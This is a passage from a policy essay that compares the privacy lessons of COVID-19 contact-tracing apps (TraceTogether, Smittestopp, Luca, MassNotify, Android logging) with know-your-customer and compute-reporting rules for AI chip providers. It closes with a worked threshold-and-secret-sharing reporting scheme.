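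The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) limited public agencies to using identifiable data for contact tracing, except in investigations and prosecutions of seven categories of serious offense. These include terrorism, kidnapping, rape, causing death, and drug offenses punishable by death. Ministers could not lengthen the list by order. People could refuse any demand that broke the rules, and an official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The earlier rules that Tan described capped the fine at S$5,000.

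The law greatly narrowed the power the police had held since the app's launch, but it also formalized an exception that ministers had said did not exist. Chandran (2021) reported that activists warned the government could change its mind again. In September 2021, however, the home affairs minister said that from February to August the police had not accessed any contact-tracing data for investigations (Shanmugam, 2021, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether the Singapore Police Force has*).

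Few people left the program over the disclosure. About 350 asked the government to erase their data that January, and the total passed 1,100 by April. The share of the population with the app or token rose from just over 70 percent in December to more than 80 percent by February 1, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act On The Use Of Personal Digital* (2021). It reached 92 percent in May. These figures are weak evidence of trust because of the entry rules for shops and workplaces. Some users responded by pausing the app or leaving the token at home, which can't be measured from registrations.

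### Norway, Australia and a German check-in app

Norway's privacy regulator, Datatilsynet, acted against the country's first app, Smittestopp, before anyone had misused its data. The app sent Bluetooth contacts and GPS locations to a central server for contact tracing and research on how people moved. In June 2020 Datatilsynet announced that it would temporarily ban the app from processing personal data. It argued that with few infections and few users, the app's benefits did not justify such a large intrusion. The health institute had not shown that it needed the location data, and users could not agree to contact tracing without also agreeing to research.

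The institute disagreed but stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. Norway released a decentralized app that December. The later finding that Smittestopp had detected contacts well suggests that the order deprived Norway of a useful tool. But the regulator's objections to the location data and the bundled consent would have applied even to an effective app.

In May 2020, soon after releasing the COVIDSafe app, Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the app's data for anything but contact tracing. The ban applied to the police. But in November the country's intelligence watchdog reported that agencies had collected some of the data incidentally while lawfully collecting other information. The law allowed this incidental collection. The watchdog found no evidence that any agency had decrypted, accessed or used the data, so the limits on use appear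 to have held.

Police in Mainz, Germany, obtained and used data from Luca, an app that replaced the paper guest lists restaurants had to keep. It was not an exposure-notification app. People checked in by scanning a code, and Luca stored their contact details and visits in encrypted form on a central server. Both the venue and the local health office had to take part in unlocking the data.

After a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant in November 2021, the police asked the health office for help finding witnesses and obtained the details of 21 guests. According to Luca's makers, the health office had simulated an infection so that the restaurant would release the data. German infection law prohibited this use, and the prosecutors later apologized.

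The encryption worked as designed, but it provided no way to verify that an outbreak was real. The police could not have obtained a list of a venue's visitors from Germany's decentralized Corona-Warn-App, which also offered check-ins but stored them on phones without names.

### What Android phones wrote in their logs

In February 2021 the privacy research firm AppCensus found that Android phones were copying contact-tracing identifiers to the system log, a running record that helps engineers find faults and that other software could read. According to the firm's *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data*, Google's version of the exposure-notification framework logged every identifier the phone broadcast or received. For each received identifier, it also logged the sending phone's current Bluetooth address.

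Android has prevented ordinary apps from reading the log since 2012. But phone makers and network operators preinstall apps, many of which have special permission to read the log. AppCensus found 54 such apps on a Xiaomi phone and 89 on a Samsung phone. Both companies' privacy policies mentioned collecting log data.

If a phone maker had collected Lena's and Jonas's logs, it could have found Lena's identifiers in Jonas's log and concluded that the two had met. After Lena published her keys, it could have worked out that she was infected and that Jonas had been exposed. With logs from many phones, the company could have built a graph of who met whom, which decentralization was supposed to prevent.

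The logs could also help reveal where people had been. Some companies and volunteers keep databases of Bluetooth addresses and where they were detected. Matching an address in Jonas's log to such a database could show where he had met Lena. AppCensus found no similar fault in Apple's version, but iPhone owners were still at risk because nearby Android phones logged the identifiers their iPhones broadcast.

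AppCensus reported the fault to Google on February 19, and Google decided it was not serious enough for a reward. Joel Reardon, a co-founder of AppCensus, said that removing a single line of code would fix it. AppCensus made the fault public after more than 60 days. The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private* (2021) reported conflicting accounts of Google's response. Google said it had immediately started rolling out a fix, while AppCensus said Google had repeatedly dismissed its concerns until The Markup's reporter called.

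Neither Google nor AppCensus found evidence that anyone had collected the codes, but Google could not see what other companies' apps had done with the logs. Stopping the logging did not delete any copies that had already been sent from the phones.

Two users sued Google that April. In June 2022 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a settlement (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2022). The settlement provided no money, according to Law Street Media's *Court Gives Nod to Settlement in COVID-19 Tracing Software Class Action*. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, reported that Google confirmed its changes in April and May 2021 had addressed the problem.

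AppCensus stressed that this was a mistake in Google's software, not a flaw in decentralized contact tracing in general. The protocol was not at fault, but users could not choose it without the software, and the mistake remained for months on phones whose owners had heard that their contacts would never leave the device.

### Data sent by the rest of the phone

On Android, the framework was part of Google Play Services, background software that many apps depend on. Leith and Farrell (2020) measured what Play Services sent to Google. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers question Google Play component of COVID tracker apps*, they studied the apps of nine European countries, including Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Ireland, and found Play Services much more troubling than the health authorities' own software.

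Even in a "privacy conscious" configuration, Play Services contacted Google about every 20 minutes. Each connection revealed the phone's IP address, which can indicate its rough location. Play Services also sent the phone number, the owner's email address, the serial numbers of the phone and SIM card, and details of the apps running on the phone. Users of the contact-tracing apps could not turn Play Services off.

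None of this revealed whom the owner had met, and the apps had not caused it. Researchers had raised the same concern about Android phones for years, according to Silicon Republic's *A study has flagged potential privacy concerns for contact-tracing app users*. But governments were now asking whole populations to use software that depended on Play Services. Privacy International's *Study finds gaps in GAEN contact tracing apps privacy protection* notes that health authorities had assessed the privacy risks of their own apps, but nobody had published such an assessment of the Google and Apple component.

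Unrelated apps could also pick up the Bluetooth signals. *Proximity Tracing in an Ecosystem of Surveillance Capitalism* (Dehaye and Reardon, 2020) examined commercial code built into several apps with more than 100 million installations in total. The code was already sending its maker full lists of nearby Bluetooth devices. With small changes, such code could have recorded identifiers along with locations and compared them with the published keys.

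Troncoso and colleagues had argued that large-scale snooping would require special equipment. Dehaye and Reardon showed that a company could use its customers' phones instead, and could track even people who had never installed its apps. They found no evidence that anyone had done so.

The health authorities' own apps also had weaknesses. *A Security & Privacy Analysis of US-based Contact Tracing Apps* (Mitra, 2022) compared the code of 24 American Android apps with their privacy policies and concluded that every app violated its own policy.

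| Finding | Apps, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Included code that can collect location | 20 |
| Could contact servers over unencrypted connections | 14 |
| Contacted servers outside the United States | 13 |
| Stored data where other apps might read it | 9 |
| Used weak encryption | 6 |

The largest number, the count of apps with location code, is the least convincing. The code belongs to a standard library that switches an app to a dark color scheme after sunset. An app cannot get the phone's location from Android without a location permission, and Mitra's list of the apps' permissions does not include one, so the code probably never obtained a location. Of the 13 apps that contacted foreign servers, only two had explicitly promised to use American servers.

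Mitra also reported that 22 apps generated their Bluetooth identifiers with a predictable random-number generator, but under the Apple–Google framework the operating system, not the app, generates these identifiers. Mitra examined the code without running it, so the study shows what the apps might have done, not that any data leaked. Still, excluding the location finding, 22 of the 24 apps would have at least one reported problem. Outside checks were rare, and states that had commissioned one had not published the results.

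### Automatic installation in Massachusetts

Massachusetts released an Android app called MassNotify in April 2021. Only about 5,000 people downloaded it, according to a later lawsuit. That June, Google added MassNotify to Android phones in the state as a setting, so people could take part without downloading anything. The plaintiffs said the software appeared on more than a million phones without the owners' knowledge, had no icon on the home screen, and came back after some owners deleted it.

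Six people sued the state in a case that began in November 2022. They called the setting spyware and argued that it violated the US Constitution by searching their phones and taking up storage space. They also alleged that it exchanged and logged Bluetooth addresses even on phones whose owners had never switched it on.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2023) answered that the setting was off by default and that the state received only anonymous totals. Screenshots in the plaintiffs' own complaint showed that the setting had used no mobile data, and no battery power since the last full charge. In *Google/Apple Exposure Notification Due Diligence*, Leith and Farrell found that Google had silently installed the underlying framework on Android phones, but it appeared to stay inactive until the user opted in. They tested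 phones that needed a separate app, so their result supports the state's account but does not prove it for the later setting.

The state's lawyers also wrote that national servers matched the keys, although in the framework's design phones do the matching. The description was probably careless, but the mistake mattered because the case was about what the government could see.

The judge let the case proceed. Stieber (2026), in *Massachusetts Agrees to Delete Data From App It 'Secretly Installed' During Pandemic*, mentions only the property claim, but the plaintiffs' lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance reported in *Court Upholds NCLA Suit Against Massachusetts Covid Contact Tracing App* that the search claim also survived. The two sides then negotiated a settlement. In December 2025 the court rejected their first plan because the public notice would have reached too few people, according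 to Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Covid Data Settlement Rejected Over Newspaper Size* (2025). The court approved the settlement on March 31, 2026.

The health department agreed to destroy the data it had received from the setting and certify that it had done so. Bloomberg Law's *Massachusetts Agrees to Delete Data Collected by Covid 'Spyware'* (2025) reported that for five years the department may not have similar software installed on Android phones without the owners' permission, unless the law authorizes it. The department admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether the setting had tracked anyone.

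The way the setting arrived on phones damaged trust, regardless of what it recorded. StateScoop's *Massachusetts public health agency settles contact-tracing app lawsuit, agrees to delete data* quotes a user who wrote, "This app somehow installed itself on my phone." People who find government software they did not install have little reason to believe it is harmless, and few can check whether it is.

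### Records that exist and records nobody collected

Singapore's police could demand TraceTogether records because the government held them. Under the same order, the operator of a decentralized app could have handed over a list of patients' keys, which was already public. The operator could not have told police whom a user had met, however serious the crime or broad the police's powers.

Laws can protect records that exist, as Australia's did, but a government can change those laws after people have handed over their data. Singapore's law explicitly covered data collected before it took effect. It gave users more protection, but a later parliament could reduce that protection in the same way.

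Police can still seek data about people who use a decentralized app. Vaudenay warned that officers might search suspects' phones for codes. They can also ask Google or a phone company for other information, such as internet addresses and account details.

Software flaws can leak data from either design. A bug can expose a central database, and a careless line of code can copy identifiers out of a phone's protected storage. The likely damage differs, because someone who breaks into a central server may get everyone's records at once, while the Android fault exposed people's contacts only to companies that collected logs from their phones or from phones nearby. But the police could have demanded those logs once a company had them, so a leak can create the kind of record that a decentralized design was meant to avoid.

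### Shutting the systems down

Troncoso and colleagues promised that DP-3T would shut down on its own when the epidemic ended. Patients would stop uploading data and people would stop using the app. The server and the phones would delete their remaining data after 14 days, so nobody would have to decide to destroy a database.

Centralized systems needed such a decision.

| System | Design | When it ended | What happened to the data |
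|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's first Smittestopp | Centralized | June 2020 | The health institute deleted the data after the regulator intervened |
| Australia's COVIDSafe | Centralized | August 2022 | The law required the government to delete the data |
| Singapore's TraceTogether | Centralized | Deactivated February 2023, closed January 2024 | The government announced that it had deleted the data |
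| Massachusetts's MassNotify | Decentralized | May 2023 | The servers shut down, but the state still held data that it agreed in the settlement to destroy |

Singapore's law required the government to stop collecting data and delete identifiable records once a minister decided that the system was no longer necessary. This duty covered records in the tracing system and any copies that agencies had used for tracing. As introduced, the bill did not mention copies that the police had obtained for a criminal case. The public had to trust the government that the records were gone, since outsiders cannot inspect every copy of a central database.

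The decentralized systems came close to keeping DP-3T's promise for contact records, because phones deleted them automatically. But other data lasted longer. Researchers were still publishing results from the NHS app's anonymous packets after the app closed. Massachusetts still had data to destroy nearly three years after its servers shut down. Anyone could also have saved a copy of the published keys before the server deleted them.

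The Association of Public Health Laboratories, which ran the American servers, shut them down in May 2023, when the national health emergency ended. MassNotify stopped working, but its setting stayed on people's phones, much as Hoepman had warned that the framework would outlast the pandemic. Massachusetts could not remove the setting remotely, and Google said it could do so only by updating every Android phone. The state published instructions for owners who wanted to uninstall it.

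## What compute overseers need to know and how far the comparison holds

The apps could keep contact records away from health authorities because nobody needed those records to send a warning. How much a government needs to know about AI chip users also depends on what it wants to do with the information. It would need different data to help police trace hackers, keep computing power from Chinese companies and find out who trains large AI models, which have all been among the aims of American rules and proposals since 2024.

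### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covers anyone who rents processing, storage or networks, even on a free trial. It sets no minimum size for the identity checks, so they would apply to a customer hosting a small website as well as one training an AI model.

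Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- payment details, such as a credit card number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and phone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer reaches the account, with the date and time of each visit.

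A company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it or exercises substantial control over it. Suppose three people own a startup in São Paulo, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The provider would have to identify the first two, but the third only if that person had substantial control.

American customers are exempt only if all their beneficial owners are also American. A provider would therefore have to ask every customer about ownership to find out which are exempt.

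The provider, not the government, would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it. The proposal lists "law enforcement requests for such records" as one reason for keeping them. No single database would hold everyone's details, but police could ask each provider for its records, much as Singapore's police could ask for TraceTogether data. The log of visits may be the most revealing record, since two years of entries could show when a company's engineers work and where they travel.

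The proposal would require providers to use encryption or other means to withhold the records from employees who don't need them. The Department of Commerce also included a definition of "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics," but the identity checks would still require providers to collect the underlying details.

A separate section of the proposal covers reports on the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department would publish the technical conditions for which models count. These reports are much closer to compute reporting than the identity checks, because they concern large training runs instead of everyone with a foreign account.

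The proposal had not taken effect when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, collected its text in March 2025. President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it in January 2025.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could often rent them instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

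Chip sales faced tighter limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries, even if the company is elsewhere. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) added conditions about renting. Recipients of licensed chips had to carry out "rigorous" know-your-customer checks, and the government wanted a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and other named places.

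The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, applies the parent-company test to renting more generally. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so exporters cannot avoid the duty by asking no questions.

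The rule also requires a license when a data center operator starts supplying such a company after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions."

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for what counts as significant as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach that limit. It applies to one data center or to several linked ones that share work as a single system. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

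An operator that wants to follow the rule has to find out:

- who the customer is, and who directly or indirectly owns or controls it
- where its ultimate parent has its headquarters
- how much computing power it can use across linked sites
- whether it is using that power for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online store, because the rule exempts these.

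None of this requires a copy of the customer's model or training data. Company registers can help establish ownership, and a rental contract shows capacity. The exemption is harder to check. Suppose a social media company with a Chinese parent rents 2,000 chips to recommend videos. It needs no license for that use, but it could train a language model on the same chips the next week. The operator would have to take the customer's word or look more closely at what the chips are doing. An exemption for harmless uses may lead to more monitoring than the limit itself.

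The government sees only some of this information. Operators with no customers above the limit have no reason to apply for a license under the new control, so they can keep their customer records to themselves. But the rule also requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt only if the exporter reports the shipment to the government.

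All these provisions serve to deny access. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the aim is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI.) A British company could train the world's largest model in a British data center without triggering the parent-company test, so a government that wanted to know about every such project, whoever ran it, would need a different rule.

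### Voluntary reports under the Cloud Security Act

IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that American law prevents cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, which leaves them unsure whether they can report a customer they suspect of misusing their chips. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let companies report such customers to the Commerce Department.

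Gottheimer, a sponsor of the bill, said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing," but his co-sponsor Moolenaar said it would require them to verify their users' identity, which goes further than the voluntary reports that IANS describes.

Under a voluntary system, the provider would decide whether to report a customer, who might never know, whereas the apps let patients decide whether to upload their own keys. Reports would also depend on the provider's suspicion rather than a fixed amount of computing power. A cautious provider might report many innocent customers, while one more concerned about revenue might report nobody.

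| Measure | Customers it covers | What the provider has to find out | What the government receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 KYC proposal | Foreign customers of any size | Identity, owners, payment details and a log of visits | Records that law enforcement requests, and reports on large AI training | Proposed |
| November 2026 rule, remote access | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, above 12,000,000 TPP | Ownership, headquarters, capacity and any exempt use | License applications | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |
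| Cloud Security Act | Customers associated with US adversaries | No fixed list | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |

### What providers can measure without reading a customer's data

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for compute reporting in 2023 in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They took the idea from banks, which have to report suspicious customers. Their scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, unlike the identity checks in the 2024 proposal. The government would set the threshold high enough to exempt most customers and change it as the technology developed. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report those that posed a high risk.

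Egan and Heim saw an advantage in controls on rented computing power over controls on chip sales. A government cannot easily take back a chip after a sale, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer can use and cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt compatible rules, since customers could otherwise rent from a provider abroad.

In 2024 Heim, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They gave providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. To limit the intrusion, they proposed using non-confidential information that providers largely have already. They argued that this information could reveal how much computing power a job has used and whether it is training a model or running one.

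The amount of computing is the easier of the two to determine. Providers commonly bill by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours rented and each chip's top speed gives the most computing the customer could have done. Nobody has to open the customer's files, and an auditor can check the result against invoices.

Identifying the type of job requires more interpretation. Training a large model usually keeps many chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, while the load from answering users' questions rises and falls through the day. But some training methods have the model generate large amounts of text and then learn from it, which looks partly like ordinary use. A customer could also disguise a job. An overseer who wants more certainty about what the chips are doing therefore needs the provider to inspect their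 use more closely.

Even an exact measurement of computing power is weak evidence of danger. A large climate simulation may use as many chips as an AI model, and two models trained with equal computing power may have different abilities. An overseer can use the measurement to decide where to ask questions, much as people could use a Bluetooth match to decide whether to get tested, although the match could not show that they were infected. Demanding a model's design, training data or test results is far more intrusive than demanding a count of chip-hours. A rule can require the count from everyone above a threshold and the other information only when there is a specific reason.

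### Comparing the two through structured transparency

Structured transparency means designing the flow of information so that people can use it for an agreed purpose and little else. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues set it out in 2020 in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They began from what they called the copy problem, which is that people who hand over information lose control of how the recipient uses it. TraceTogether's users ran into this problem when they learned that the police could obtain their data.

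Trask and colleagues divided the solution into five parts.

- **Input privacy** lets someone compute with information without seeing it.
- **Output privacy** prevents the recipient of a result from working backward to the information behind it.
- **Input verification** gives the recipient reason to believe that the information going in is genuine.
- **Output verification** lets the recipient check that the computation was correct.
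- **Flow governance** determines who can change the rules or use the information for something else.

The apps had all five to some degree, and each has a possible counterpart in compute reporting.

| Part | Exposure-notification apps | Compute reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Phones matched codes without sending contact records to a server | A provider could calculate a customer's use and report only whether it passed a threshold |
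| Output privacy | A warning did not name the patient, and private analytics added noise to totals | A report could leave out exact dates and amounts, but there are few large customers to hide among |
| Input verification | A one-time code showed that a laboratory had confirmed the infection | Invoices and meters can confirm use, and ownership records can help confirm identity |
| Output verification | Experts could inspect published code, and servers could check proofs that phones' answers were valid | An auditor could repeat the calculation from a provider's records |
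| Flow governance | Apple and Google restricted what health authorities' apps could do | A law would have to restrict what the government could do with reports |

Input privacy carries over well when a customer uses one provider, because that provider already has the figures. It is harder to preserve when the customer splits its work. Under the November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP, a company could rent 7,000,000 from each of two unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at both. Catching this requires adding the two figures together. The providers could send both to the government, as in a centralized app, or use a method like the one behind private analytics to compute the total without revealing either figure.

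Output privacy is a much worse fit. Apple and Google hid individual answers in totals that could cover 100,000 phones or more, while a compute overseer may be interested in only 20 customers. If the government publishes that one company in a small country passed the threshold, people in the industry can probably guess which one. Adding enough noise to hide whether a particular company passed the threshold would also hide it from the overseer. Health officials could do without individual answers because they wanted to know how an epidemic was developing, but an overseer enforcing a limit needs to know which company exceeded it.

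BlueTrace is therefore a closer model for enforcement than DP-3T. Singapore's health authority received a patient's encounters only after a positive test, and a compute rule could keep customers' identities with the provider until they passed a compute threshold. But another law could allow other uses of the records, as one did in Singapore.

Flow governance would also have fewer outside checks. Apple and Google could stop a government from adding location sharing to its app. Cloud companies are less able to refuse a government's demands, because they need chips that governments license. Limits on the use of compute reports would have to come mainly from legislation and the courts, or from a technical design that never gives the government the extra data.

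### A party that would rather not be seen

There appears to be no published comparison between exposure notification and compute reporting. Egan and Heim took banking as their model, where companies have long had to report on customers who would rather not be reported. The apps offer no precedent for reporting on unwilling people. They warned users of possible exposure, which users had reason to want to know, and the health authority did not need their names for them to benefit. A compute report gives an authority information about a customer, who may gain nothing from it and may lose access to chips.

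Troncoso and colleagues decided against policing users, even patients who broke isolation, which made sense for a voluntary health tool. But a government looking for a company that is evading a chip ban needs a system that detects misbehavior, and one that didn't would be useless however well it protected privacy.

Missing data also mattered less for the apps, because each warning could do some good regardless of how many others the app missed. The English and Welsh app covered only a small share of contacts and still prevented an estimated one million cases in its first year.

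Partial coverage may be less useful for compute reporting than for exposure notification. Suppose 20 companies are training models above a reporting threshold and 19 of them appear in reports. Coverage is 95 percent, far higher than any tracing app achieved. But if the overseer is looking for a secret weapons project and the twentieth company is running it, reports on the other 19 will not reveal it. The missing company is also unlikely to be random, because companies with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid reporting.

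How much a missing report matters depends on why the government wants the reports. If it fears an accident at a well-known AI company, that company will probably obey the law, and its report is useful even if another company's is missing. If it wants to follow the growth of the industry, 19 reports out of 20 give a good picture. The comparison with the apps is much stronger for these purposes than for the November rule, which targets companies trying to get around restrictions.

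Supporters of the apps also hoped that minimizing data would persuade people to join by protecting their privacy. Cloud customers would not need persuading if the law required their providers to report. Collecting less data could still reduce opposition to the law and limit the damage from a leak, but it would not by itself reveal hidden projects.

### Why the provider's role helps

The best answer to the problem of unwilling customers is that cloud providers would do the reporting. An app depended on Lena to carry her phone, take a test and enter a code. A cloud customer cannot rent 5,000 chips without the provider knowing, because the provider has to supply and bill for them. To stay hidden, the customer has to deceive the provider or get its help.

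A customer can still hide who controls it by renting through a reseller or a shell company, so both the 2024 proposal and the November rule look beyond the name on the account to the customer's owners. The parent-company test is only as reliable as the ownership records. A decentralized app could rely on a laboratory to confirm an infection, but no comparable test shows who really controls a company.

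The argument also fails when the developer owns the data center, as several of the largest AI companies do. The provider and the customer are then the same company, which would be reporting on itself. An overseer would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the chip maker's sales records or the site's electricity use. The November rule partly avoids the problem by putting duties on chip exporters as well as data centers, so an exporter must still check even if the operator says nothing.

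Providers are also easier to inspect than phone users. No health authority could have checked whether millions of people were carrying their phones with tracing switched on. There are far fewer large data centers, and their buildings, power use and specialized chips are hard to conceal. An auditor could compare a provider's reports with its invoices and chip purchases without giving the government a list of every customer.

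Governments have some leverage over operators too. A business that will need new chips has reason to worry about future export restrictions, much as governments that wanted a working app needed access to Bluetooth. But the Bureau of Industry and Security evidently does not expect this to be enough everywhere, since it plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists import restrictions and temporary export bans among the possible consequences. A provider has little reason to report honestly if it profits from a forbidden customer and its country doesn't investigate, so limiting the data in a report is safe only if someone can detect a false one.

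Companies have their own reasons to limit what they report. A rival could learn from the size and timing of a training run when to expect a new model or how much its developer is spending. A foreign intelligence service could use the location of the chips to choose a target. A government database of every large training run would collect these secrets in one place, as a central contact server would have collected people's encounters.

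This does not give a company the same claim to privacy as a patient. Companies routinely give tax and safety regulators confidential information, and a corporation has no family or private life to expose. But some of the information covered by the proposed rules is personal. The 2024 proposal would apply to individuals who rent cloud services, and it would also cover the home addresses of some company owners and the times and places from which people log in. An overseer interested only in large training runs would not need most of those details.

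## A worked compute report using the apps' methods

If compute reporting worked like the apps, cloud providers would keep the usage records and tell the government only that a customer had passed a threshold. The scheme below is an invented example that nobody appears to have published as a whole. Two of its parts resemble suggestions in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and that they exchange information privately to catch customers who split their work among providers.

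The scheme has four rules.

1. Each provider meters how much computing capacity every customer has, day by day.
2. The provider compares that figure with a threshold on its own systems. If the customer is above it, the provider reports the customer's name and the date.
3. The providers jointly work out whether a customer's total across all of them passes the threshold, without showing one another their figures.
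4. Customers below the threshold appear only in totals, which the providers send out through private analytics.

The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, the figure in the November 2026 rule. That rule restricts companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in certain countries, but the example covers every customer.

### Metering at one provider

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

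1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

A customer would therefore cross the threshold with its 758th chip, at 12,000,656 TPP. Rounding the speed down to 1,978 gives 15,824 TPP per chip and moves the crossing to the 759th chip, so the government would have to publish one official rating for each chip model. Both per-chip figures are close to the one implied by an older American rule, since rescinded. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that rule's quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each.

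The meter has to record the type of chips as well as how many there are. By IFP's figures, Nvidia's newer GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 on 4-bit numbers, so about 200 of them reach the threshold.

Providers can take both from their billing records, which Heim and colleagues thought would be very difficult or impossible for customers to falsify. Names, addresses and payment details are much easier to fake. The meter's count of the chips a customer rents is therefore much more reliable than its record of who the customer is.

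TPP measures capacity, not work done. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting level in a since-revoked 2023 executive order, would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s would need nearly 20 years. A report using a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would therefore include many customers who could not complete such a run in any useful time. A government interested only in the largest projects could set the threshold far higher and collect fewer names.

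### Adding up capacity across providers

Suppose a customer rents 400 H100s from provider A and 400 from provider B. Each meter shows 6,332,800 TPP, a little over half the threshold, so neither provider reports anything. The customer's total is 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the threshold. The November rule might not add the two figures either, because it combines only linked data centers.

The providers can compute the total using the secret-sharing method that Apple and Google used for private analytics. Each provider splits its figure into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers run by separate organizations. In this example, the arithmetic wraps around at 100,000,000. Provider C also takes part, although it has no business with the customer.

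| Provider | Customer's capacity (TPP) | First server's share | Second server's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,332,800 | 71,204,500 | 35,128,300 |
| B | 6,332,800 | 18,650,000 | 87,682,800 |
| C | 0 | 44,900,300 | 55,099,700 |
| Sum | 12,665,600 | 134,754,800, which counts as 34,754,800 | 177,910,800, which counts as 77,910,800 |

The two sums add up to 112,665,600, which counts as 12,665,600, the correct total. Neither server can tell how much the customer rents from A or B. C also submits shares, of zero, and these look just like the others, so neither server can tell which providers the customer uses.

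Adding the sums would reveal every customer's exact total, including those far below the threshold. Apple and Google's system needed only this addition because health authorities wanted the totals. The compute scheme needs a further step called secure comparison, in which the servers calculate with their shares to reveal only whether the total is above 12,000,000. This takes more computing than addition, but the servers would handle perhaps thousands of customers instead of millions of phones.

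Providers would have to submit daily figures. If they sent only each month's peak, a customer that moved 400 chips from A to B halfway through the month would seem to have 800. Daily figures avoid that false alarm, and secret sharing keeps the extra detail hidden.

Daily sums would still miss a customer that used one provider after another. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended measuring both the rate of computing and the total number of operations. The providers could add up chip-hours in the same way and compare the total with a second threshold.

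The joint sum's usefulness depends on the size of the project the government is looking for. A customer that wanted 60,000 H100s without passing the threshold at any one provider would need 80 providers, while one that wanted 800 would need only two. Each provider's own comparison would therefore be enough to catch nearly all the largest projects, and the joint sum would matter mainly for customers not far above the threshold. The joint sum is also the most complicated part of the scheme, so a government worried only about very large training runs might do without it.

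The sum is also accurate only if every provider takes part and tells the truth. If B stays out, the total is 6,332,800 and nothing happens. If B enters a false figure of 2,000,000, the shares hide it just as they would hide a true one. A provider could prove that its figure was within a plausible range, much as phones did in private analytics, but that proof can't show that the figure matches the chips in the building.

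Each day the provider would give an auditor a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing that day's figure. The auditor would later open a random sample and compare the figures with invoices. Heim and colleagues likened selective checks on customers to tax audits, and the same approach would suit the providers.

### One identifier for each customer

A's and B's figures can be added together only if both providers enter them under the same customer. Unlike the apps' ephemeral identifiers, a company's identifier has to last and be the same at every provider.

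The providers also have to agree on who the customer is. If A rents to a parent company and B to its subsidiary, both have to trace the accounts to the same owner before their identifiers can match. So the scheme depends on the kind of know-your-customer check that collects the most information. Heim and colleagues thought thorough checks were practical because few customers rent at frontier scale. They pointed to banks' checks on high-risk clients, which can include commissioned intelligence reports on a company's owners. At 758 chips there would be more customers to check, so the cost of each check would matter more.

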